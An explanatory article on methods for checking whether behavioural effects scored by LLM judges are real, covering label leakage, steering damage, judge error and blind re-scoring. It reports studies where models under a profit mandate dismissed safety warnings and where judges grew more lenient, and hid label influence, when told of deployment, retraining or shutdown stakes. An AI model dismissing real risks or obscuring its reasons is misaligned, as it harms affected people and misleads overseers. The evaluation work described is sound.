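# Checking Whether a Behavioural Effect Scored by an LLM Judge Is Real

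## How an LLM-judged effect can be false

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or classifies another model's outputs against written instructions. Researchers use judges to measure behaviour that has no answer key, such as sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth), deception or refusal. In a common kind of study, researchers change a model, have a judge score its outputs with and without the change, and report that the behaviour rose or fell.

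An LLM-judged effect can be false even if the arithmetic is right and the sample is large. The judge may have reacted to a label that revealed which outputs came from the changed model. Or the change may have damaged the model, so its text no longer shows any behaviour clearly. Researchers can check for these problems by scoring the same outputs again without the label, measuring the behaviour without a judge, and testing whether the changed model still works normally on unrelated prompts.

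### How a judged experiment runs

A judged experiment has at least two conditions. In the baseline condition the model runs as it is, and in the changed condition it runs with the researchers' intervention. The researchers use the same prompts in both conditions and store every output. They put each output into a judge prompt, send it to the judge, and collect a score. The judged effect is the mean score in the changed condition minus the mean score in the baseline. If the judge only answers yes or no, the effect is the difference in the percentage of yes answers.

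Storing the outputs lets anyone score the same text again under different conditions. If the result changes, the difference comes from the scoring, since the text is the same.

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the responses fixed and changed other parts of the judge prompt, such as the reference answer and the rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. When they listed the rubric from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5, GPT-4o gave a different score to about 24% of the 2,780 responses in one benchmark, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so for 46%. Most of these shifts were small (0.29 points on average for GPT-4o, counting the responses whose scores did not change). A judge's score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the response, so a comparison between conditions needs the same judge prompt, word for word, in both.

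*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) put 340 items to six models from different developers, once as a plain request and once with added pressure towards a compromised answer, which produced 4,080 responses. All six models then judged every response against lists of labels fixed in advance, for 24,480 judgments. Each response received the label chosen most often by the five models that had not written it. The judges were not told which model had written a response, but they saw a note on what each item was meant to probe. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that this note in effect reveals the expected result.

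That comparison changed the prompt, but many of the studies where false effects are a worry intervene inside the model instead, by steering or ablation. While a language model runs, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it updates from layer to layer. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write this as $h' = h + \alpha f$, where $h$ is the activation, $f$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength. They compute $f$ by averaging the activations under instructions that induce a trait and subtracting the average under neutral instructions. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the trait. Ablation removes a direction $r$ from the activation. If $r$ has length 1, the result is $h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$, which has no component along $r$.

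Jalal-Kamali also tried adding and ablating a direction in Llama 3.3 70B, the only one of the six models that allowed it. Adding the direction raised the behaviour under study from 0% to 86% of responses, and ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length changed nothing. A random or unrelated direction used this way is called a control direction, and it shows what any disturbance of that size would do.

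### Three routes from the condition to the score

A judged effect establishes that something about the condition reached the score. There are three routes it could have taken.

An intervention can lower the judge's sycophancy score by making the model less sycophantic, so that its answers contain less flattery for the judge to detect. This is the effect the study is meant to measure, and usually the one claimed in its abstract.

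An effect can be false because something in the judge's input reveals which arm an output came from, and the judge's scores respond to that information. It could be a label such as "steered", a file name, a system prompt pasted in with the answer, or a sentence about the hypothesis. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that merely describing an item as the judge's own work or another model's shifts its score.

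Cues of this sort turn up in places where few people would look. For *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, the researchers replaced directory names with blind identifiers and struck out model names in the agents' own text. They even withheld the cost per token, because a price can identify a vendor. It is also easy to blind a judge to one thing and forget another. The raters in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) did not know which model had written an answer, but they did see the condition label of the video clip that the answer described. (There the label belonged to the original protocol for human raters. In a study of an intervention, the same arrangement would be a leak.)

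An intervention that is too strong can create a false effect by making the model produce loops, fragments or confused prose. A judge asked whether a fragment contains flattery will quite likely answer no, so the sycophancy score falls as it would if the model had become more honest.

Izawa and colleagues measured this damage on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini judged each output, giving it one score from 0 to 100 for the trait and another for coherency. Coherency fell as they steered harder, and fell soonest when they steered towards an extreme persona. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the output was already incoherent. A stable benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a steered model still writes normally.

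The damage can also grow in step with the effect. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) took its calm and stormy passages from Joseph Conrad's novel *Typhoon*. It used a trained classifier (a probe) to measure how well steering worked and an LLM judge to rate coherence. Strong steering in the middle layers worked best, but coherence degraded at high strength. The eight settings selected for further use averaged 3.5 for coherence, compared with 4.91 for Conrad's own passages. An effect that gets larger with stronger steering is therefore not necessarily real, because damage would produce the same curve.

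### Which control addresses which route

Blind re-scoring checks whether a judged effect depends on information about each output's condition or source. Researchers remove whatever reveals either one, score the same stored outputs again, and compare the two effects. Blinding cannot remove cues in the writing itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges favoured their own medical answers by 1.24 rank positions when every author's name was hidden, and showing the names changed that figure by less than 0.1 positions.

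Some measures don't need a judge, such as the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer, an exact match with a known string, or whether a task succeeded. Labels can't affect these measures, but damage to the model still can, because a broken model also gets answers wrong and fails tasks. The substitute also may not measure the same behaviour that the judge was scoring.

A coherence gate guards against mistaking damage to the model for a behavioural effect. Before seeing the results, the researchers commit to interpreting an effect only if the changed model still produces normal output. They can check the scored outputs themselves or the model's responses to neutral prompts, which are unrelated to the behaviour under study. For example, a change specific to sycophancy should have little effect on how the model answers a request for a soup recipe.

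One way to measure "little" is KL divergence. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and KL divergence measures how far one such distribution, P, lies from another, Q:

$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The unchanged model gives them probabilities P = (0.9, 0.1) and the changed model gives Q = (0.7, 0.3). The first token contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7), about 0.226, and the second contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), about −0.110. The sum is about 0.12 nats. Identical distributions give 0. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.15 nats, so a reported value needs to include the order used.

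As a rough guide to what people tolerate, *From Latents to Wires* (2026) accepts a direction for ablation only if the next-token KL divergence on ordinary writing requests is at most 0.1. KL divergence measures any change in the probabilities, including harmless rewording, so a high value does not prove damage. The model may also break down on the prompts the study is about even when the divergence on neutral prompts is low.

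### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a team steers a model away from sycophancy and stores 100 outputs from the baseline and 100 from the steered model. Its judge prompt happens to include the name of the condition. Someone then removes the name and has the same judge score the same 200 outputs again.

| Scoring of the same outputs | Baseline: sycophantic | Changed: sycophantic | Judged effect |
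|---|---|---|---|
| Informed judge (sees the condition) | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | −30 points |
| Blind judge (does not) | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | −18 points |

When the judge sees the condition labels, its scores show that steering halved sycophancy, a fall of 30 points. Without the labels the fall is 18 points, so the other 12 came from telling the judge the condition. This takes both rounds of scoring at face value. The same judge can score the same text differently on two occasions, so a team would want to repeat each round to measure how much the counts vary. The baseline count was the same in both rounds, which could easily happen with real data, because a label such as "steered to reduce sycophancy" gives the judge a reason to score the steered outputs differently, while "baseline" suggests nothing in particular.

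The remaining 18 points are not necessarily the true effect. Suppose somebody reads the outputs and finds that 20 of the 100 changed ones are broken text, all of which the blind judge scored as "behaviour absent". The blind re-scoring was sound, but it couldn't correct for this because the outputs are broken with or without their labels. The counts don't show how many of those 20 would have been sycophantic if the model had written them properly, so the 18 points could be mostly a change in behaviour or mostly damage.

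### Random error and error that depends on the condition

A judged effect can be false if the judge makes different mistakes in the two conditions, or makes the same mistakes at different rates. All judges make mistakes, so mistakes alone are not a reason to reject an effect.

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no judge. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of outputs with the behaviour that the judge marks as having it. Specificity (Sp) is the share of outputs without the behaviour that the judge marks as lacking it. If the true rate of the behaviour is $p$, the judge will on average report a rate of $Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the raw judged rate is therefore biased. For example, a judge that says yes to every output reports a rate of 100% whatever the true rate is.

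Judge errors are less of a problem for differences between conditions, up to a point. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, the judged effect is the true effect multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, that factor is 0.85, so a real fall of 20 points shows up as 17. The individual mistakes also add scatter, which averages out as the sample grows. If the true effect is zero, such errors leave the judged effect at zero, apart from sampling variation, which a confidence interval is meant to cover.

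This changes when the judge's accuracy differs between the arms. Schultzberg takes the same judge, supposes that 65% of the changed outputs truly have the quality it looks for, and lowers its sensitivity by three percentage points on the changed outputs only. A true improvement of 2.0 points then appears as a decline of 0.25. With a true effect of zero, the same formula gives a measured decline of 1.95 points, all of it judge error. A larger sample makes this worse in a sense, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong number.

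The invented example fits this description. If the blind judge was right about every output, and the 30 outputs the informed judge flagged in the changed condition were among the 42 the blind judge flagged, then the informed judge's sensitivity was 100% in the baseline and 30/42, or 71%, in the changed condition. Multiplying that 29-point gap by the 42% of outputs that really were sycophantic gives the 12-point difference.

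Gaps of this size occur in real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, so the true scores were known. On mathematics, Gemma 3 12B was ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.003, in effect a tie, but the judge Mistral Large put it 0.046 behind Qwen. On biology, Gemma was ahead by 0.048, but the judge put it 0.127 behind. The confidence intervals for both judged differences excluded zero. For the biology answers, $Se + Sp - 1$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

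Fiedler compared two separate models, and the gap between a model and a lightly steered copy of itself may well be much smaller. But a small gap can still reverse the sign of the measured effect, as a three-point difference in sensitivity did in Schultzberg's calculation.

The same problem may also occur within a single study. Jalal-Kamali reports agreement between judges using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On items that ask a model to reveal its reasoning, kappa was 0.91 for the prompts with pressure and 0.40 for the plain ones. Some of that gap is probably an artefact, because kappa drops when nearly all outputs have the same label, as they did for the plain prompts. Jalal-Kamali explains the gap by saying that the two kinds of prompt pose different classification problems, in which case equal accuracy across conditions is a poor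 assumption.

The direct remedy is to have people label a sample of outputs from each condition and estimate the judge's accuracy separately for each. Labels from only one condition are not enough. When Fiedler corrected the biology comparison with a single shared estimate of accuracy, the judged difference moved from −0.127 to −0.330, further from the true difference.

The labels also need to come from people who read the text without knowing its condition. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns against labelling items by how they were produced, such as counting every output from a "sycophantic" arm as sycophantic. A judge can agree with such labels by detecting some other difference between the arms. A judge's consistency is also weak evidence of its accuracy. Chen and colleagues had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence,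 and then edited the claims. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have.

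## What a label does to a judge's score

A label can change an LLM judge's score even when the text stays the same. In experiments from 2026, labels shifted scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in one study, changed most of the verdicts in another, and had almost no effect on some judges. None of these experiments used the labels "steered" and "baseline", so applying their results to a study of an intervention requires some justification.

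### Crossing the label with the source

In most evaluations the labels are true, so the label and the source of the text change together. If a judge gives higher scores to work labelled as its own, the label could be the reason, or the work could be better. Chae and colleagues separated the effects of label and source with a crossed design, in which each judge scored its own work and another model's work, each under a true label and a false one.

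They also avoided prose, since a judge might recognise its own style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story constraints. The same ten models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the elements depend on one another, and whether the story would have a point worth telling. The main outcome is the average of the four scores.

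In a first round the judges scored every selection without labels. For each judge, the researchers then picked 40 pairs, each with one of the judge's own selections and one from another model, whose blind averages were at most 0.25 points apart. In the second round the prompt opened by calling the selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". With three repetitions, this gave 4,800 evaluations and the following means:

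| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selection | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's selection | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moves the score by 0.42 or 0.43 points, while changing the source moves it by 0.01 or 0.02. A study that used only true labels would have produced just the scores of 4.92 and 4.48, and could have reported their 0.44-point difference as self-preference, even though the label caused nearly all of it.

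Chae and colleagues estimated these effects with a mixed-effects model:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L\,\text{label} + \beta_A\,\text{actual} + \beta_{LA}(\text{label}\times\text{actual}) + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selection}} + \varepsilon$$

Here "label" is 1 if the prompt calls the selection the judge's own, and "actual" is 1 if it really is. $\beta_L$ is the effect of the label, $\beta_A$ is the effect of the source, and $\beta_{LA}$ measures whether the label's effect differs for selections that really are the judge's own. $u$ and $v$ account for differences in strictness between judges and in quality between selections, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The estimates were +0.43 for the label (p < .001), +0.02 for the source (p = .689) and −0.01 for the interaction (p = .823).

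Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, had barely distinguished between selections in the blind round. In a robustness check without them, the label moved the average score by +0.47 (p below .001) and the source by +0.08 (p = .293).

The researchers chose pairs that the judge already scored about equally, so the near-zero source effect mostly confirms that the matching worked. It doesn't show that judges' scores are unaffected by who produced something.

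All ten judges gave work a higher score when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, with gaps from 0.19 points (Llama 4 Maverick) to 0.65 (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). Compared with the blind round, six judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labelled as its own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

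The direction of the label's effect also depended on what the judges were scoring. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals scored on a 1–10 scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

### Why a label needs a placebo

Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels than in the blind round. This may have nothing to do with authorship, because the labelled prompts opened with a sentence that the blind prompt didn't have, and a judge might react to any added sentence. To test this, researchers need a placebo label that looks like the real one but carries no relevant information.

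*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five conditions, one of them a placebo. The judges read a document and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary or called a tie. In most of the experiments, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases, so they were about equally good. When two people checked 100 of the pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92. The labels nevertheless attributed summary 1 to an LLM and summary 2 to an older system that extracts sentences from the document.

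| Condition | What the judge sees | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| BLIND | No labels | The judge's choices without any cue |
| TRUE | The original labels | Compared with BLIND, the total effect of the labels |
| FLIP | The same labels, swapped | Compared with TRUE, whether choices follow the meaning of the labels |
| PLACEBO | A credible badge with no information | Compared with BLIND, the effect of having any label |
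| REVEAL-AFTER | Swapped labels, then the original ones after the verdict | Whether the judge revises its verdict when the labels change |

"TRUE" is a loose name for the paraphrase pairs, because an LLM wrote both summaries. The five judges were small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a plain prompt that asked directly for a verdict, they never called a tie, and chose summary 1 this many times out of 1,000:

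| Judge | BLIND | TRUE | FLIP | PLACEBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The placebo results cast doubt on these judges' apparent strong preference for text labelled as an LLM's, which comes from comparing only the BLIND and TRUE columns. Gemma chose summary 1 in 460 more cases with the real labels, but also in 420 more with an uninformative badge. That leaves only 40 choices for the label's meaning to explain, although its effect could be larger, because the count with real labels had reached the maximum of 1,000. For Mistral, the placebo accounts for the whole shift. Qwen moved in the opposite direction under the placebo, so researchers can't measure the effect of having a label once and subtract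 it everywhere.

The FLIP column supports the same conclusion. If the judges were following the meaning of the labels, swapping the labels should have made them choose summary 2 most of the time, but all five still preferred summary 1. I wouldn't rely much on this column, though, because another table in the same paper shows plain-prompt choices under FLIP moving towards summary 2 by 21 to 25 percentage points. The two tables can't both be right, although they roughly agree on the placebo for four of the five judges. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals.

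The labels made almost no difference when both summaries were the same text. The judges called a tie about 98% of the time and split their remaining choices almost evenly. The plain prompt produced no ties in the main experiment, so this test probably used a more structured prompt.

In the REVEAL-AFTER condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the plain prompt. Mistral had chosen summary 1 every time under both TRUE and FLIP, but it still changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal. The new labels alone are unlikely to explain that, and it is more likely that any correction prompts the judge to revise.

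The explanations changed too, even where the verdict was the same as in BLIND. In these cases, Mistral's explanations matched the displayed label about 43% of the time, Llama's 25% to 35%, and the other three judges' 10% or less. Tapwal and colleagues also report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the old and new explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, this corresponds to a cosine similarity between −0.50 and −0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). That is implausibly low for two explanations about the same summaries, so the reported distance is a poor guide to how much the wording changed.

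One remedy that worked well on these pairs was to make the judge write notes with quoted evidence before giving any scores. Gemma then called a tie 937 times without labels, 925 times with the TRUE labels and 928 times with the placebo. A tie was usually the right answer here, so the result doesn't show whether such a judge would still detect a modest real difference.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used a placebo to test a different kind of addition. They gave judges of research proposals a packet of low-level facts, which changed the scores slightly. A matched placebo packet showed that the effect came from the packet's format, not the facts.

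### Splitting the effect of an earlier score

Labels often come in bundles. A file might record that a text is a revision, which attempt it is and what score the last attempt received. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, added such information in stages. In condition C0 the judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. C1 added a note that the answer was a revision. C2 contained the revision note, an attempt number and an earlier score. The total effect then splits into two parts:

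$$\underbrace{C2 - C0}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{C1 - C0}_{\text{revision framing}} + \underbrace{C2 - C1}_{\text{remaining metadata}}$$

The earlier scores were random numbers below 4, the acceptance threshold on a 0-to-5 scale, so they contained no information about the answer. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts, 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's output is).

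Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in C2 than in C0, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The total effect was −0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, −0.41 for GPT-4.1 and −0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, but only −0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. For Llama-3.1-8B it was −0.01, with an interval that included zero. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The average effect was larger for factual questions (−0.34) than for code review (−0.05).

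Kapetanovic and colleagues give separate figures for all three conditions in two tests with GPT-4.1 as the judge. One test used a single creative-writing text, which they chose because it showed a strong effect. The other used 222 messages that an earlier classifier had put in the wrong category, and C2 included that category in place of an earlier score.

| Test | C0 | C1 | C2 | Revision framing | Remaining metadata | Total |
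|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, creative-writing text | 5.00 | 4.80 | 4.36 | −0.20 | −0.44 | −0.64 |
| Wrong categories corrected | 21.6% | 23.0% | 11.3% | +1.4 points | −11.7 points | −10.4 points |

Revision framing accounted for nearly a third of the total in the creative-writing test. In the classification test it had no noticeable effect (C0 and C1 differed by three messages), and the remaining metadata halved the number of corrections.

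The remaining part can't be attributed to the earlier score alone, because C2 also adds the attempt number and changes the layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues warn about this, and say that separating the effects would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number, which is again a placebo. The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the earlier score matters. For the creative-writing text, the probabilities GPT-4.1 gave to the digits 4 and 5 were almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. For a summary of a text on relativity, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score.

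Telling the judge to ignore the metadata didn't reliably work. On the relativity summary, the total effect was −0.43 without a warning and −0.46 with one. But on a separate set of 219 messages that the original classifier had got right, adding a wrong category lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning and not at all with it.

### From authors and scores to "steered" and "baseline"

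There is decent evidence that label effects aren't confined to authorship, although an author's name, an earlier score and the name of an experimental condition are different kinds of information. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two responses 72% of the time when the first was labelled "New (2025)" and the second "Old (1950)", but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) is closer to how a condition label would leak in practice. It had LLM judges score 90 texts under different filename labels, found that the labels introduced bias, and suggests scrambling any metadata before the analysis.

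Telling a judge what its scores will lead to can also change them, even though this describes neither the author nor the text. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges mark 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about what would happen to the evaluated model. Without that sentence, DeepSeek-R1-32B marked 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses in one benchmark as unsafe. When the prompt said that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users, this fell to 23.3%. The other two judges' rates fell by 4.0 and 7.3 points on the same responses. Verdicts on formulaic refusals, which are plainly safe, hardly changed.

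Gupta and colleagues interpret this as leniency in response to the stakes. But they had expected the deployment sentence to make judges stricter, and it had the same effect as threats of retraining or shutdown. The results would look the same if these judges became more lenient after *any* extra sentence, and the experiment had no placebo sentence to rule this out. The distinction hardly matters to someone worried about a leaked condition label, since the verdicts moved either way.

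Some results suggest smaller effects. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing the models' names slightly weakened the judges' preference for their own answers. A judge may not connect a model name with itself, which could be why the label "your own selection" had a clearer effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that stating who wrote a piece of code typically changed average scores by no more than half a point out of ten. As a share of the scale, that limit is not far below the 0.43 out of seven that Chae and colleagues measured.

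Effects of that size can still matter in an intervention study, because each arm gets a different label. If the labels "steered" and "baseline" changed scores as much as "own" and "other" did, a study using a seven-point scale would report an effect of about 0.4 points for an intervention that did nothing.

Whether they would differ that much probably depends on the label's wording. "Steered to reduce sycophancy" suggests an answer to the judge's question, as the wrong categories did in the classification test, where the share of verdicts agreeing with the wrong category rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. "Steered" alone suggests no answer, so the closest comparison is the placebo badge. The evidence on that badge comes mainly from small models choosing between near-identical texts. None of these experiments had a judge score sycophancy or deception under a condition label.

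The direction of the bias is just as hard to predict. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges associating words like "revised" with higher quality, yet the revision note lowered GPT-4.1's score for the creative-writing text. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), the same kind of added context moved different judges in opposite directions. So a team can't estimate the bias from someone else's judge and subtract it.

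A check can't rely on the judge's stated reasons either. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in 4,560 judgments and found no references to the consequences. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) likewise found that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash almost never mentioned the source labels that had shifted their preferences.

A team can measure the bias directly by applying the crossed design to its own outputs. It would show the judge every baseline output and every steered output under both labels, then fit the same model as Chae and colleagues. It would not match the outputs for quality, because it wants to measure the difference between them. $\beta_A$ then gives the judged effect with the label held fixed, $\beta_L$ gives the effect of the label, and $\beta_{LA}$ shows whether the label matters more for one arm's text. With 0/1 coding, $\beta_A$ and $\beta_L$ are the effects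 when the other variable is 0, so if the interaction is large, the team would need to look at all four means. For 100 outputs per arm, this takes 400 judgments instead of 200. Another 200 with neutral labels such as "batch 1" and "batch 2", assigned at random, would supply the placebo.

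## Re-scoring the same outputs with information removed

Suppose the judge scores the same outputs again, with whatever revealed their condition removed. If the effect changes, the removed information was probably responsible for part of it. The crossed design described above measures a label's influence more fully, but it needs false labels. Blind re-scoring doesn't need them, and it measures the effect without the label, which is the figure a team would want to report.

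### The procedure

1. Freeze the outputs, so that both rounds score identical text.
2. List every field the judge saw. The list should come from the prompts that the scoring program actually sent, because templates and written descriptions leave things out.
3. Remove the fields that reveal the condition, such as labels, file names, notes on the hypothesis and any system prompt that only one arm received. The remaining wording and layout should be the same in both arms.
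4. Give the outputs random identifiers and shuffle them, so that neither the name nor the order reveals the arm.
5. Keep the judge and the rubric fixed. This includes the model version, the temperature and the rule for combining several judges' verdicts.
6. Score every output with the blind prompt. Score every output once more with the original prompt too, to see how many verdicts change when nothing has been removed.
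7. Compare the two effects item by item, and report an interval for the difference between them.

The third step is awkward when the conditions differ in the user's request, as in Jalal-Kamali's comparison of plain and pressured prompts, because the judge may need the request to understand the answer. One solution is to show the judge only the part of the request that both versions share.

For the last step, let $s_i$ be the informed judge's score for output $i$ and $b_i$ the blind judge's score for the same output. The change in the effect is

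$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{\text{changed}}(b_i - s_i) - \text{mean}_{\text{baseline}}(b_i - s_i)$$

In the invented example, the informed judge flagged 60 baseline outputs and 30 changed ones as sycophantic, and the blind judge flagged 60 and 42. If 12 of the changed outputs went from no to yes and every other verdict stayed the same, Δ is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18. If the team ignored the pairing and treated the two effects as results from separate samples, the interval would be about −7 to 31, and the team couldn't tell whether the label had mattered.

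The totals alone are not enough for this calculation. If five baseline verdicts had flipped in each direction, the baseline count would still be 60, but the interval for Δ would widen to about 3 to 21. If one prompt produced several of the outputs, those outputs aren't independent, so a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) should draw each prompt together with all its outputs.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the label had no influence. If the effect is 7 points and the interval for the change runs from −10 to 10, the label could still account for the whole effect.

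### Blinded and unblinded assessors in clinical trials

In some clinical trials, blinded and unblinded assessors have judged the same outcome in the same patients, much as in blind re-scoring. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 of these trials, with 4,391 patients and mostly subjective outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36% (the ratio of the two odds ratios was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.96). *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) did the same for the time until an event, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) gives the corresponding ratio as 0.73. Comparisons between separate trials, some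 with blinded assessors and some without, show little or no average difference. The 2016 review puts their average ratio at 1.01, and *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) found 1.00 across 858 trials, with no sign of a difference even for subjective harms. However, separate trials differ in many other ways, and *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) rates the evidence from within trials as more certain.

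The 2012 review also shows why a high agreement rate can't rule out bias. In the 12 trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Yet in the typical trial, reclassifying about 3% of patients would have eliminated the bias. Disagreements were more common among treated patients (a median of 28%) than among controls (16%), and they tended to favour the treatment. This kind of bias depends on which arm the disagreements fall in and which arm they favour, and neither can be worked out from an overall agreement rate.

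Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average as a correction factor, because the ratio in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4.

### A profit mandate, scored with and without the reasoning

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether ordinary business language makes models more willing to dismiss signs of danger. Eight reasoning models, each from a different developer, played a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. They reviewed a document that contained an ambiguous warning sign and a reassurance from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below a reporting threshold.

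The baseline system prompt described the role and the company's policies. The main treatment added a short paragraph that made profitability the assistant's primary objective and warned against both needless escalation and missed risks. A third condition also stated the costs of each mistake. Three documents, three conditions, eight models and 50 repetitions gave 3,600 outputs.

Three LLM judges (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) classified each output as conservative, neutral or permissive, and the majority label was used. An output was permissive if the model accepted the expert's reassurance and neither flagged nor escalated the concern. The main treatment raised the permissive share by 6.8 percentage points, and the third condition by 5.4.

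The effect varied widely between models. The main treatment raised the permissive share by 20.7 points for o4-mini, but by roughly nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3. Because the effect varied this much across only eight models, the average is less certain than one might expect from 3,600 outputs. In four of the paper's five regression analyses, the main effect was clearly above zero. The fifth, which allowed for clustering by model and included fixed effects for model and document, gave p = 0.06.

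The judges had also seen each model's reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. Under the main treatment, the models used the profit objective to dismiss the risk in 36.1% of the traces, compared with 24.2% in the baseline, so the judges could have been scoring that reasoning instead of the final assessment. All 3,600 outputs were therefore scored again with the trace hidden. The effect went from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and 94% of the labels stayed the same.

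The nearly unchanged effect is better evidence than the 94% agreement rate, which means that about 216 labels changed. If all of these had been on outputs from the main treatment and had moved into or out of the permissive category in the same direction, the effect would have shifted by 18 points. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.991 between the two rounds across the 72 combinations of model, document and condition. But if the permissive share varies widely between models and documents, a shift of a few points in every treated combination would barely lower that correlation. An interval for the 0.1-point change would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

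Two people, one with expertise in safety and compliance, also labelled a sample of 100 outputs. On whether an output was permissive or not, the judges agreed with the two people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two raters, was 0.71 and 0.81 between the judges and the two people, and 0.68 between the two people themselves.

That is reassuring about the judges in general, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the mandate. A sample of 100 contains about 33 outputs per condition, so the difference in permissive share between two conditions could have a standard error of up to 12 points. That is too few outputs to confirm or refute an effect of 6.8 points. Hróbjartsson and colleagues recommend against checking unblinded assessors on a blinded subsample for the same reason. The paper also gives only one set of kappas for all conditions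 combined, and doesn't mention whether the two people knew which condition an output came from.

### Why hiding the trace does not hide the condition

Even without the trace, the judges read text that the model had written under its system prompt. The required output includes a rationale for each finding, a reason for or against telling the board, and summary notes. A model with the profit mandate could write in any of these that an investigation would cost more than it was worth, which would be a clue to the condition. The clue is imperfect because baseline models also brought up money, and in 56% of the baseline traces they used profitability as an argument *for* escalating.

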